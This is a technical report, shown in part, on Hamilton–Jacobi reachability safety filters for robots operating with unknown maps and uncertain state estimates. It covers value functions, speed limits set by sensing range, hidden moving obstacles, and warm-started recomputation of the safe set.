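# Reachability safety filters when the map is unknown and the state is uncertain

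## What a reachability safety filter assumes about the state and the map

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's main controller and its motors. The main controller, which may be a path planner, a trained neural network or a person with a joystick, proposes a command, and the filter either passes it through or replaces it with a safer one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the proposed command preserves safety, a fallback policy that supplies the replacement, and an intervention rule that determines how the fallback policy takes over from the main controller.

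Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method from control theory that supplies both the monitor and the fallback. It computes, usually before the robot moves, every state from which a collision is unavoidable. A vehicle can be in such a state well before it touches anything, because it is too close to a wall for its speed. A robot that starts outside this dangerous region and switches to the fallback just before it reaches the edge provably does not collide. The proof assumes that the robot knows its own position and motion exactly and knows where every obstacle is.

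### The value function

The method starts from a model of how the robot moves,

$$\dot{x} = f(x,u,d).$$

Here $x$ is the state, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed, and $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change. The control $u$ comes from a set $\mathcal{U}$ of commands that the motors and brakes can deliver. The disturbance $d$ comes from a bounded set $\mathcal{D}$ and represents effects such as wind and wheel slip. The function $f$ has to be regular enough that a starting state and the two input signals determine a single trajectory.

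As an example, a vehicle drives straight towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance $p$ to the wall and its speed $v$, with $\dot{p} = -v$ and $\dot{v} = u$. It can brake at up to $a = 2$ m/s², it cannot reverse, and for now there is no disturbance.

The designer then defines a failure function $l(x)$, which is positive outside the failure set (the states the robot must never enter) and zero or negative inside it. A common choice is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle. For the vehicle, $l = p$.

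On its own $l$ is a poor alarm, since it only reaches zero at the moment of impact. The value function looks ahead:

$$V(x,t) = \inf_{d(\cdot)} \; \sup_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l(\xi(\tau)).$$

Here $\xi(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ on the trajectory that leaves $x$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the end of the horizon. The minimum over $\tau$ measures how close the trajectory comes to failure, so a trajectory that enters the failure set counts as a failure even if the robot later leaves the set. The supremum over control signals makes this minimum as large as possible, and the infimum over disturbances makes it as small as possible.

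In *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026), the disturbance follows a non-anticipative strategy, meaning it may depend on the control applied up to the present instant but not on future control. This gives the disturbance a slight information advantage over the control and makes the resulting notion of safety conservative.

The states with $V \le 0$ form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure whatever the control does. The states with $V > 0$ form the safe set.

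For the vehicle the best control is full braking, which takes $v^2/(2a)$ metres, so

$$V = p - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 2 m/s the vehicle needs 1 m to stop, so $V = 2$ when it is 3 m from the wall. At 0.8 m from the wall, $V = -0.2$. The vehicle hasn't hit anything yet and $l$ is still positive, at 0.8, but no command can prevent the crash.

This formula holds only if the horizon is long enough to include the whole stop, which here takes one second. With a horizon of half a second, the braking vehicle covers only 0.75 m, so the computation would classify the state at 0.8 m as safe even though the vehicle cannot stop in time. Designers therefore usually extend the horizon until $V$ stops changing, which happens for many systems of interest, according to Wang and colleagues. The converged function, written $V(x)$, no longer depends on time.

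### The equation and the filter law

Nobody can compute $V$ by trying every trajectory. Dynamic programming replaces the search by a condition that has to hold at each state separately, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x,\nabla V),\; l(x) - V(x,t)\right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x),$$

$$H(x,\nabla V) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

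The gradient $\nabla V$ describes how $V$ changes with each component of the state. Its product with $f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the robot moves, and the Hamiltonian $H$ is that rate under the best control and the worst disturbance.

Since the smaller of the two terms in the braces is zero, neither can be negative. If $l - V = 0$, the closest approach to failure is now. If the other term is zero, the closest approach lies in the future, and $V$ stays constant along the trajectory while both sides play optimally. When no time is left, the margin is the current value of $l$. This is the end condition, and a solver works backwards from it. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, state the equation under the Isaacs condition, which means that swapping the maximum and the minimum in $H$ doesn't change the result. Models in which control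 and disturbance enter as separate added terms satisfy this condition.

The braking formula passes this test. Its gradient is $(1, -v/a)$, so $V$ changes at the rate $-v - (v/a)u$. Full braking, $u = -a$, makes the rate zero, and anything gentler makes it negative. For example, a vehicle that coasts at 2 m/s loses 2 m of margin every second.

The same gradient yields the fallback control,

$$u^*(x) = \arg\max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,d),$$

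and with it the filter law,

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } V(x) > \varepsilon, \\ u^*(x) & \text{if } V(x) \le \varepsilon, \end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal control, the command that the main controller proposed, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive margin. Wang and colleagues switch at exactly zero, but they count $V = 0$ as safe. Under the convention used here $V = 0$ already means failure, so the switch has to come a little earlier.

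A real filter needs the margin anyway, because it checks $V$ only at intervals. Suppose the filter runs ten times a second, and a vehicle moving at 2 m/s barely passes a check while the main controller is accelerating it at 2 m/s². By the next check, the vehicle has travelled 0.21 m and its stopping distance has grown from 1 m to 1.21 m, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 m at that speed.

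Researchers call this law least restrictive because it leaves the main controller alone except near the boundary, but there it takes over abruptly. If the main controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, the command can flip back and forth, making the robot move erratically. Filters built on control barrier functions, a related kind of certificate, avoid much of this by choosing the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

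Computing $u^*$ requires the gradient of $V$, which may not exist everywhere. For example, $V$ has a kink directly in front of the centre of a pillar, where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. The converged $V$ may not even be continuous, though the finite-horizon version is whenever $l$ is bounded and Lipschitz continuous (its slope is bounded).

### Where the map and the state enter

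The filter depends on the map through $l$. Computing the signed distance at every state requires the position of every obstacle, and any error in those positions carries over to $V$. Suppose a chair 1 m in front of the wall is missing from the map. At 2 m/s, the filter computes a safe margin until the vehicle is 1 m from the wall and only then commands full braking, when the vehicle has already hit the chair. A designer can treat unknown space as an obstacle, but that still requires a correct record of which space is known.

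While the robot runs, the filter law requires $V$ and $\nabla V$ at the true state $x$, but the robot has only an estimate computed from sensor readings. An error in the estimate can make the filter switch after the last safe moment or choose the wrong fallback.

*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the map is known in advance, but still assumes that the vehicle's state is sensed accurately and that perception is perfect within the sensor's range.

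The worst-case disturbance in the reachability game accounts for errors in the motion model, but not for errors in the state estimate or the map. Bajcsy and colleagues let $d$ stand for external disturbances and for mismatch between the model and the real dynamics. If a slippery floor can reduce the vehicle's braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the worst-case braking is 1.5 m/s², the value function becomes $p - v^2/3$, and the stopping distance at 2 m/s grows from 1 m to 1.33 m.

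But $d$ affects the vehicle's motion, while a sensing error affects the number that the filter looks up. Suppose the range sensor reads 0.3 m too long. At 2 m/s, the extra 0.33 m allowed for a slippery floor happens to exceed this error, but at 0.5 m/s the allowance is only 2 cm. No bound on the braking loss gives the right margin at every speed, because the sensor's error does not depend on speed. Even at 2 m/s, a vehicle on a slippery floor needs the 0.33 m to stop, which leaves nothing to cover the sensor error.

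More fundamentally, the definition of $V$ lets the control depend on the exact state. A controller that works from sensor data has to apply the same command in every state that could have produced the data, and there may be no command that is safe in all of them.

### What the sign of V proves

Even with a perfect map and a perfect state estimate, inferring safety from $V$ requires what the literature calls a level set theorem. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, July 2026) points out that several published versions, including the standard one by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), omit a condition they need.

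The corrected theorem covers finite horizons. Besides the usual regularity of $f$, it requires the failure set to be closed (it contains its boundary). It also requires that, for each state and control, the velocities the disturbance can produce form a convex set (it contains the line segment between any two of its points). Under these conditions, the unsafe states are exactly those with $V \le 0$, and the safe states are exactly those with $V > 0$.

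Their counterexample shows that if the disturbance set is not convex, $V$ can be zero at a state from which the controller can avoid failure. A point moves in the plane with $\dot{x}_1 = u + d$ and $\dot{x}_2 = 1$, where the control $u$ can take any value between −1 and 1 but the disturbance $d$ can only be −1 or +1. The failure set is the origin alone, and the point starts below it on the line $x_1 = 0$. If $d$ could take every value between −1 and 1, it could cancel $u$ and hold $x_1$ at zero until the point reached the origin. With only two values, it can switch rapidly between them to keep $x_1$ arbitrarily close to zero, but not exactly at zero. Once $x_1$ moves to one side, the controller pushes at full strength towards that side and the point cannot return. $V$ is still zero because it is defined as an infimum, which no single disturbance strategy attains here.

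This has almost no practical effect on obstacle avoidance, because only states with $V$ exactly zero are in doubt. A strictly positive value still proves that a state is safe, and a strictly negative one that it is unsafe. The missing condition also holds automatically when the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and ranges over a convex set, as the braking loss above does. Hirsch and colleagues write that practitioners need not worry. The update does settle the convention, which is to treat obstacles as closed sets and $V = 0$ as unsafe, so a vehicle that stops with its bumper touching the wall counts as having collided.

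### The cost of computing V

The braking example can be solved with a formula, but most robots require a numerical solution, and the standard method solves the variational inequality on a grid over the state space. With $N$ points along each of $n$ dimensions, the grid has $N^n$ cells, so each added state variable multiplies the computation and memory by $N$. A car on a flat track already has five dimensions: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, concluded that this growth makes applying the method directly intractable in most cases.

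Faster hardware has raised the limit but not removed it. As Weekly and Bayen (2026) write in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, "we only move the constants." Their solver for graphics processors handles a four-dimensional problem with 31 points per dimension, about 920,000 cells, in 16 milliseconds. This is fast enough to recompute $V$ inside a control loop, whereas earlier tools took minutes to hours. At 51 points per dimension, the same problem takes 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a loop that runs 30 times a second. A six-dimensional problem with 51 points per dimension would need 17.6 billion cells and about 70 gigabytes to store one copy of $V$.

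Neural solvers do not need a grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) represents $V(x,t)$ with a neural network. The correct values are not available as training data, so the network is trained on the equation itself. At randomly sampled states and times, the training procedure measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the variational inequality and the end condition, then adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. Training begins at the final time, where $V = l$ is known, and moves gradually backwards. The network uses sine activation functions because both the equation and the fallback control need an accurate gradient, and the error was about ten times larger with more common activation functions.

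On a three-dimensional pursuit problem with a known solution, DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the volume after 16 hours of training. Bansal and Tomlin then used it to solve a nine-dimensional game with three vehicles in 20 hours. The solution included states from which a pursuer can drive two evaders into each other, which the usual shortcut of analysing vehicles two at a time misses. Li and colleagues have since reported an error of 0.11% on a two-dimensional example and applied their method in up to 50 dimensions. In the high-dimensional runs, they compared the network's predictions with simulated trajectories, which tests consistency but is a weaker check than comparison with the true tube.

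Even a 0.43% error can be dangerous, because misclassified states tend to lie near the boundary of the tube and the least restrictive law allows the robot to travel right up to that boundary. Bansal and Tomlin concede that the network will inevitably make prediction errors and that this makes theoretical guarantees difficult. Grid methods are also inexact, but their approximation provably converges as the cells shrink. A trained network has no such guarantee unless someone verifies it separately.

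### Three kinds of guarantee

The classical result is a deterministic guarantee that the robot stays out of the failure set over the whole horizon for every disturbance signal with values in $\mathcal{D}$. The guarantee depends on its premises, so it no longer applies if, for example, the floor is more slippery than $\mathcal{D}$ allows.

Once the robot's knowledge of its state is a probability distribution, such as the bell curve that many estimators report, an absolute promise is usually out of reach, since the distribution gives some small probability to states inside the wall. Two weaker promises take its place. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the failure set and $\delta$ for the tolerated risk. A pointwise guarantee bounds the probability of failure at each single instant,

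$$\Pr[\,x(\tau) \in \mathcal{L}\,] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \tau \in [t,T],$$

while a trajectory-level guarantee bounds the probability of any failure during the run,

$$\Pr[\,x(\tau) \in \mathcal{L} \text{ for some } \tau \in [t,T]\,] \le \delta.$$

The trajectory-level bound implies the pointwise one, but the converse is false. With $\delta = 1\%$ and ten checks a second, a ten-second drive has 100 checks. The risk of at least one failure during the drive is 1% if the same 1% of drives account for the failures at every check, 63% if the checks fail independently, and can reach 100% if no two failures ever fall in the same drive. All three cases satisfy the same pointwise guarantee. Passengers care about the risk of the whole drive, but Paudel and Borquez prove only the pointwise bound and name the trajectory-level bound as the stronger goal.

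## Treating unsensed space as an obstacle

The missing chair caused a crash because the map marked its place as free. Bajcsy and colleagues' framework instead treats every place as an obstacle until a sensor has reported it empty. The failure set is then everything outside known free space. It includes the walls and furniture that the robot has detected and all the space it has not yet seen, much of which is probably empty.

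Write $\mathcal{F}_t$ for the region that the sensor reports as empty at time $t$, with $\mathcal{F}_0$ a region known to be empty at the start. Known free space is the union of these reports,

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \bigcup_{s \in [0,t]} \mathcal{F}_s.$$

The failure function $l_t(x)$ is the signed distance to the edge of $\mathcal{M}_t$, positive inside and negative outside. Solving the variational inequality with $l_t$ until it converges gives a value function $V_t$, which replaces $V$ in the filter law. Every $T$ seconds the robot solves for a new value function using the map it has gathered so far, and between updates the filter keeps using the old one. The next section covers how to solve for it fast enough.

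The main controller needs no changes. It may plan straight through unseen space, and usually has to if the goal is far away.

### Why the robot cannot collide

The proof needs five premises on top of the usual ones about the motion model and the bounded disturbance.

The robot must start inside the safe set of the initial region, which is a stronger condition than starting inside the region. With 1.5 m of clear floor ahead, the braking vehicle from the last section can start at up to 2.45 m/s. At 3 m/s it needs 2.25 m to stop, so it would leave the clear floor even if it braked immediately. A robot that starts at rest in a collision-free position satisfies the condition.

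For safety, perception must never report occupied space within the sensor's range as empty. The opposite error leaves the robot less room to move but can't cause a collision. Occlusion is harmless too, because the space behind an obstacle stays unseen and is therefore treated as an obstacle.

The world must be static, so that a place the robot has found empty stays empty.

As in the classical guarantee, the robot must know its state exactly. Here the map also depends on the state estimate, because the mapping software uses it to place each sensor reading. If the position estimate is off by 0.3 m, the region marked as free is also off by 0.3 m and may overlap a wall.

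Finally, the map must only grow. This follows from the union above, but practical mapping software often revises what it recorded earlier. If it removes a region that the robot has already entered, the robot may be in the failure set with no safe command available. A later section covers maps that contain errors.

Under these premises, the robot does not collide. The filter keeps the robot inside the free space $\mathcal{M}_s$ that it last used to compute a value function. Every place in $\mathcal{M}_s$ was empty when the sensor reported it and is still empty, and the robot is where the filter takes it to be.

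This also explains why an outdated safe set is still safe. Suppose the robot computed $V_s$ at time $s$ and has seen more by time $t$. Then

$$\mathcal{M}_s \subseteq \mathcal{M}_t \;\Longrightarrow\; l_s \le l_t \;\Longrightarrow\; V_s \le V_t.$$

Enlarging the free region moves its edge further from every point inside and closer to every point still outside, so $l$ cannot decrease. The value function is built from $l$ using minima, suprema and infima, which all preserve inequalities, so $V$ cannot decrease either. Any state with $V_s > 0$ therefore has $V_t > 0$, and the robot can switch to the new function at any moment without its current state becoming unsafe.

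For example, suppose the last update recorded 3 m of free floor ahead and the sensor has since detected 5 m. At 3 m/s, the old function gives the braking vehicle a margin of 0.75 m, and the new one would give 2.75 m. The vehicle brakes 2 m earlier than it needs to, but it doesn't hit anything. $T$ can therefore take any value in the framework, and the only drawback of slow updates is that the filter intervenes more often.

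### The speed limit set by sensing range

A robot that may not enter unseen space must be able to stop within the space it has seen. For the braking vehicle with a sensor that reaches $R$ metres ahead, the margin at the moment of sensing is at most $R - v^2/(2a)$, so its speed must stay below $\sqrt{2aR}$. With $a = 2$ m/s² and $R = 3$ m, the limit is 3.46 m/s.

A real vehicle does not brake at the instant its sensor detects something. If a time $t_r$ passes before braking starts, the vehicle covers another $v\,t_r$ metres, and the condition becomes

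$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} < R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v < -a\,t_r + \sqrt{a^2 t_r^2 + 2aR}.$$

At a sensing range of 3 m, a delay of half a second lowers the speed limit from 3.46 to about 2.6 m/s. Doubling the range to 6 m raises the limit to 4 m/s with the delay and 4.9 m/s without it, so the limit grows less than proportionally with range. The slippery floor from the last section reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², which lowers the limit at 3 m without the delay to 3 m/s.

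Any method that guarantees safety has this limit. Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, define a safe policy as one whose actions avoid collision in every environment that agrees with what the robot has perceived so far. Suppose a robot enters a state from which it can no longer avoid the unseen region. Obstacles could fill that whole region without contradicting anything the robot has perceived, and the robot would then crash. A safe policy can therefore never enter such a state, however likely it is that the region is empty.

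Treating unsensed space as an obstacle can make a vehicle much slower. Suppose the braking vehicle can also accelerate at 2 m/s² and has a top speed of 10 m/s. If its map showed that the next 100 m of floor were empty, it could cover them from rest in 12.5 seconds. With 3 m of sensing range, it needs about 30 seconds.

*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) reports the same effect in off-road drives, where a speed limiter set the maximum speed according to how far perception could confirm that unknown space was free. On one run of about 3.3 km, the vehicle averaged 6.2 m/s and slowed in some stretches partly because its sensors could not tell whether the space in and behind tall grass was free.

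Some slowness also comes from the planner. Many planners require the planned path to end with a stop in known free space, which leads to short, hesitant movements. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and Everett, 2020) instead optimises a fast trajectory through both known free and unknown space, and always keeps a backup trajectory that lies entirely in known free space. A flying robot using this method reached 7.8 m/s in unknown cluttered environments. The backup must still fit within known free space, so the stopping distance still limits speed, but the planner no longer slows the robot further. The reachability filter has the same advantage because it also lets the main controller plan into unknown space.

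### Simulations and a robot test

Bajcsy and colleagues first simulated a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that can steer but not move sideways. The car drives at between 0.1 and 1 m/s and turns at up to 1 rad/s, while a disturbance pushes it at up to 0.1 m/s along each axis. It starts with 1.5 m of clear space around it and no record of the obstacle. Because it cannot stop, it must keep moving inside known free space to stay safe.

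The experiments paired two sensors with two planners. The LiDAR, a laser scanner, covers all directions up to 3 m, and the camera reaches 20 m but covers only 60 degrees. One planner grows a tree of randomly sampled motions, and the other fits a smooth curve to the goal. In all four combinations the car reached the goal without a collision, although the planners issued commands that might have caused one. The filter intervened more often with the camera, despite its much longer range, because its narrow view leaves more unseen space around the car. The formula for the speed limit doesn't account for this, because it depends only on what lies straight ahead.

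The next simulation used scans of real Stanford buildings and a planner built around a neural network, which takes a colour image and proposes where the robot should move next. The route led through a narrow hallway and then a door. Near the doorway the door blocked most of the camera's view, but the planner continued forward and hit it. With the filter in place, the robot turned on the spot, which brought more of the surroundings into view, and then drove through. No part of the filter rewards looking around. Turning happened to be the safe command, and the better view was a by-product. (A later section covers methods that seek such views on purpose.)

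The hardware test used a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot, with the same learned planner and a stereo camera. Without the filter, the robot didn't turn sharply enough at a corner and ran into a chair. With the filter, it avoided the chair and reached the goal. Bajcsy and colleagues mapped the room beforehand because live map updates were slow and inaccurate. During the run, they gave the safety computation only the part of the map within the camera's current field of view. The test therefore covers a limited field of view on real hardware, but not the errors in a map built while the robot is moving.

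These are a few illustrative runs, so confidence in the framework must rest mainly on the proof. *SCRAMPPI* (2026) reports more runs of a planner that applies the same rule. In simulation, using a robot with a 20 m sensor, the planner treats unknown space as occupied, accumulates confirmed free space and recomputes the value function whenever the map changes. Over 100 cluttered maps it averaged 0.0 safety violations per episode, against 0.4 to 15.4 for the other planners, and had the highest success rate. The experimenters had discarded any map without a collision-free geometric route to the goal.

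### Safe but stuck

The proof does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. The vehicle in the braking example cannot reverse, so if it drives into a dead end, it will stop in front of the wall and stay there permanently, with $V > 0$ throughout.

The car can also get stuck without a dead end. At one point in Bajcsy and colleagues' camera simulation, an obstacle blocks the view, the sensor adds nothing to the map, and the filter steers the car back from the edge of the safe set. If the planner then proposes the same approach, this can happen again. Nothing in the framework breaks the cycle, and nothing prompts a planner designed without the filter in mind to try a different approach.

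In *Safely Probabilistically Complete Real-Time Planning and Exploration in Unknown Environments*, Fridovich-Keil, Fisac and Tomlin (2018) require each state the robot enters to be viable as well as safe. They note that a planner that ensures only safety may trap the robot, as when a fixed-wing aircraft enters a safe orbit that it cannot safely leave. A state is viable if the robot already knows a way from it to the goal or back to its starting state. The end of a dead-end road can be safe but not viable for a vehicle that cannot turn round.

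The algorithm builds a graph of states in known free space. In an outbound step, it samples a random state and uses an ordinary motion planner to search for a safe path to it from a state the robot can already reach from home. In an inbound step, it searches for a safe path from the sampled state back to a state that is already viable. The robot may drive to the sampled state only if the algorithm finds this return path. Each trajectory takes the robot to an unvisited viable state and then back home. The sensor reveals more free space along the way, and the graph grows. Once the goal becomes viable, the robot drives to it.

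Two theorems follow. The first is that the robot can always reach the goal or return home. Its proof uses the same fact that makes an outdated safe set safe: in a static world with perfect sensing, a trajectory that was safe once remains safe. If the algorithm finds nothing better, the robot can therefore repeat its last loop. The second theorem is that the robot will find the goal with probability 1 if this kind of safe exploration can reach it.

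This answers the objection only if the robot also starts with a viable loop and the underlying motion planner finds a path whenever one exists. The second theorem holds in the limit of infinite running time, so it gives no bound on how long the search takes. The return requirement also rules out some routes that would have worked. A robot that cannot turn round in a narrow corridor is not allowed to enter it until it has seen a way through to the goal or back home, even if the goal is just past the bend.

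Fridovich-Keil and colleagues demonstrated the method in one simulated environment and describe the demonstration as a proof of concept. A quadrotor followed plans made for a simpler vehicle that moves at constant speed. Here reachability analysis bounded how far the quadrotor could stray from its plan, and the planner enlarged the robot's outline by that amount. The goal lay straight ahead, but the direct route led into a narrow dead end just beyond the sensor's range. A planner that treated visible free space as safe would probably have steered the quadrotor in and crashed it, because the planned speed was fixed. Their planner first flew the quadrotor in tight loops near home, then widened the loops and eventually reached the goal by a detour.

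More recent work takes a similar approach. To plan under a contingency constraint, SCRAMPPI uses its sensor to detect recovery regions as well as obstacles. *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (2025) presents its exploration framework as verifiably complete and safe. The framework chooses informative viewpoints and safe paths to them, so that the boundary of known free space keeps moving outwards.

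### Predicting what lies out of sight

Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015) argue in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* that treating every unseen place as dangerous is overly conservative, because hallways usually continue round corners. In their example, a planner that must always be able to stop within observed free space slows from 4 m/s to 1 m/s as it nears a blind corner. Their planner takes the turn at 6 m/s, although every emergency stop at that speed would end in unseen space.

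Their planner replaces the worst case with a learned probability that a proposed action will take the robot into a state from which it cannot avoid hitting an obstacle in the true, hidden map. In the terms used here, this is the probability of entering the backward reachable tube of the unknown map. To collect training data, they place a simulated car at random in known maps, compute what its laser scanner would see, and pick an action. They then check against the full map whether the car could still avoid a collision afterwards. They describe each situation with four numbers: the distance to the nearest known obstacle along the action, the average visible range ahead, the length of free path straight ahead, and the speed at the end of the action.

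For a new situation $\varphi$ the predicted probability of collision is

$$f_c(\varphi) = \frac{\alpha(\varphi) + \sum_i k(\varphi,\varphi_i)\,y_i}{\alpha(\varphi) + \beta(\varphi) + \sum_i k(\varphi,\varphi_i)}.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if training example $i$ led to an unavoidable collision and 0 otherwise, and $k$ measures how similar that example is to the present situation. Together, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like five imaginary examples that encode the stopping-distance rule. On their own, they give a collision probability of zero if the robot can stop within the free space ahead and a positive probability if it cannot. In a familiar hallway, the real examples have a combined weight of 100 or more, so the imaginary ones have little effect. In surroundings unlike the training data, that combined weight drops to nearly zero, and the planner falls back on the stopping-distance rule.

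On 25 random simulated hallway maps, this planner drove about 80% faster than the safe baseline and did not crash when the penalty for collisions was high enough. On average it exceeded the stopping-distance limit by 5.75 m. On maps that led from hallways into a forest, for which it had no training data, it succeeded in all 25 trials. Without the imaginary examples it succeeded in only 12%, because it accelerated to full speed among the trees. A real model car trained only on simulated hallways crossed a cluttered laboratory in 11.5 seconds, while the baseline took 23.7. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) later achieved a 50% gain over a safe baseline with a neural network that works from camera images and also reverts to safe behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings.

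None of this guarantees safety. The planner minimises the sum of travel time and a penalty for expected collisions, so it accepts some risk whenever the time saved outweighs the penalty. Twenty-five trials without a crash are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate of up to 11%.

Janson and colleagues show that a robot can use such predictions without giving up the guarantee. Their planner guesses the unseen part of the map, for example from an old floor plan or a trained network, and uses the guess to choose where to go and to predict what the sensor will reveal on the way. Whatever the guess, the robot must not enter a state from which it could no longer avoid unseen space, so a bad guess can slow the robot down but never causes a collision. If the guess is correct, an idealised version of the planner performs as well as any safe policy can.

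In simulation, the planner of Janson and colleagues takes corners wide, which brings the space behind them into view earlier, so the vehicle has to slow down less. On random hallway maps, the learned method of Richter and colleagues matched its travel time only by accepting a collision probability of about 5%. The 80% gain in the earlier work was measured against a different safe planner, which does not consider what the robot will see after its next movement, so part of that gain came from the baseline's short-sighted planning rather than from its safety constraint. The newer comparison also has weaknesses, because Janson and colleagues trained and tuned the learned method themselves and used hallways 1.2 m wide rather than 2.5 m. Even so, it suggests trying a better planner that keeps the safety guarantee before giving the guarantee up. No safe planner can reproduce the 6 m/s turn, because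 at that speed the robot's safety depends on the hallway continuing.

### When obstacles move

Everything so far has assumed a static environment. A moving obstacle that the robot can see changes the value function, because safety then depends on their relative motion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a state may already be unsafe when the obstacle is still far away. An obstacle that the robot cannot see is a bigger problem because it invalidates the map. For example, a corridor that was empty two seconds ago may now have someone in it.

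If hidden obstacles have a maximum speed $w$, the robot can keep track of how far the damage extends. Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ be the set of places where an unseen obstacle could be at time $t$. After a short time $\delta$, it could be anywhere within $w\delta$ of that set, except where the sensor now reports empty space:

$$\mathcal{H}_{t+\delta} = \{\,y : \text{dist}(y,\mathcal{H}_t) \le w\delta\,\} \setminus \mathcal{F}_{t+\delta}.$$

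Known free space now shrinks from its edges outside the sensor's field of view. If pedestrians walk at up to 1.5 m/s, a clear circle of 3 m radius in an open hall shrinks to nothing within two seconds of leaving that field of view.

The speed limit drops too. While the braking vehicle stops, which takes $v/a$ seconds, a pedestrian who steps out at the edge of its sensing range can walk $wv/a$ metres towards it. The vehicle comes to rest before contact only if

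$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{wv}{a} < R,$$

which for 3 m of range and a walking speed of 1.5 m/s gives 2.27 m/s instead of 3.46.

Even then the pedestrian can walk into the stationary vehicle. If every contact counts as failure and obstacles can move however they like, a robot that cannot outrun them has no safe states, and the value function is useless. Researchers therefore weaken the requirement. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses passive safety, which requires the robot to come to a full stop before any contact. There are no collisions if everything that moves obeys this rule, and otherwise the robot is at least stationary when it is hit. In this report's terms, the failure set contains only contacts that happen while the robot is moving.

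Several methods build hidden obstacles into the planner. In *OA-MPC* (2022), the robot finds the boundaries of the occluded regions in its LiDAR data and assumes that a pedestrian could emerge from any of them at full speed in any direction. The region such a pedestrian could reach grows with each step of the planning horizon, and the planned path must keep its distance from that region at every step. The contingency plan is to stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) does something similar for road traffic, computing everywhere hidden vehicles could go from a range of possible positions and speeds. In three simulated intersection scenarios, its planner avoided all collisions while making reasonable progress through traffic. The paper does not track occluded areas over time, but notes that doing so could narrow the range of possible hidden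 vehicles.

Tracking also matters for the proof. In a static world, the fallback stays valid because known free space never shrinks. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a safety filter for hidden moving obstacles, needs a substitute and places a condition on the predictions. Let $\widehat{\mathcal{H}}(t,s)$ be the region that hidden obstacles might occupy $s$ seconds after time $t$, as predicted at time $t$. The condition is

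$$\widehat{\mathcal{H}}(t+\delta,\,s) \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{H}}(t,\,s+\delta).$$

Both sides refer to the same future moment, and the later prediction must be contained in the earlier one, so that a fallback manoeuvre that avoids the earlier prediction also avoids the later one. The recursion for $\mathcal{H}_t$ above satisfies this condition because new sensor data can only remove places from the set. A predictor without memory that treats all currently hidden space as possibly occupied does not satisfy it. When a parked van blocks the view of a region that the robot saw to be empty a moment ago, this predictor marks the whole region as possibly occupied, and the fallback may lead through it.

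An outdated safe set is therefore no longer unconditionally safe. The value function depends on time again, so a filter using an old one must evaluate it at the current time, not at the time of the last update. If pedestrians move at 1.5 m/s, each second without new data removes another 1.5 m of free space on every unseen side, until the robot's only safe option is to stand still. Slow recomputation can now stop the robot, whereas in a static world it only made the robot cautious.

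## Recomputing the safe set as the map changes

A sensor reading can enlarge the known free space, but the filter cannot use the new space until the robot has computed a new value function. In the simulations of Bajcsy and colleagues, computing it in full took between 21 and 52 seconds on average, for a car that drives at up to 1 m/s. The wait is safe in a static world, but the car must stay inside the old safe set until the computation finishes. Much of the computation is also redundant, because one reading changes only a small part of the map and most of the old values are still nearly correct.

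### Starting from the old solution

A grid solver normally starts from the end condition $V = l$. Bajcsy and colleagues start it from the previous answer instead, which they call a warm start. Suppose $V_s$ is the converged value function for the map $\mathcal{M}_s$, and the map has since grown to $\mathcal{M}_t$. The solver then starts from

$$W_0(x) = \begin{cases} l_t(x) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{M}_t \setminus \mathcal{M}_s, \\ V_s(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

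Newly freed cells start with the values of the new failure function $l_t$, because their old values reflect an obstacle that isn't there. All other cells keep their old values. From these initial values, the solver runs the usual variational inequality with $l_t$ until it converges to a function $W$.

This $W$ never overstates the safe set, which follows in four steps:

1. $V_s \le l_s$, because $V_s(x)$ is the smallest value of $l_s$ along a trajectory that begins at $x$ itself.
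2. $l_s \le l_t$, because free space has only grown.
3. Therefore $W_0 \le l_t$ everywhere. In newly freed cells the two are equal, and elsewhere the inequality follows from the first two steps.
4. Once the solver has worked backwards over a horizon of length $h$, its result is

$$W(x,h) = \inf_{d(\cdot)} \sup_{u(\cdot)} \min\Big\{ \min_{\tau \in [0,h]} l_t(\xi(\tau)),\; W_0(\xi(h)) \Big\}.$$

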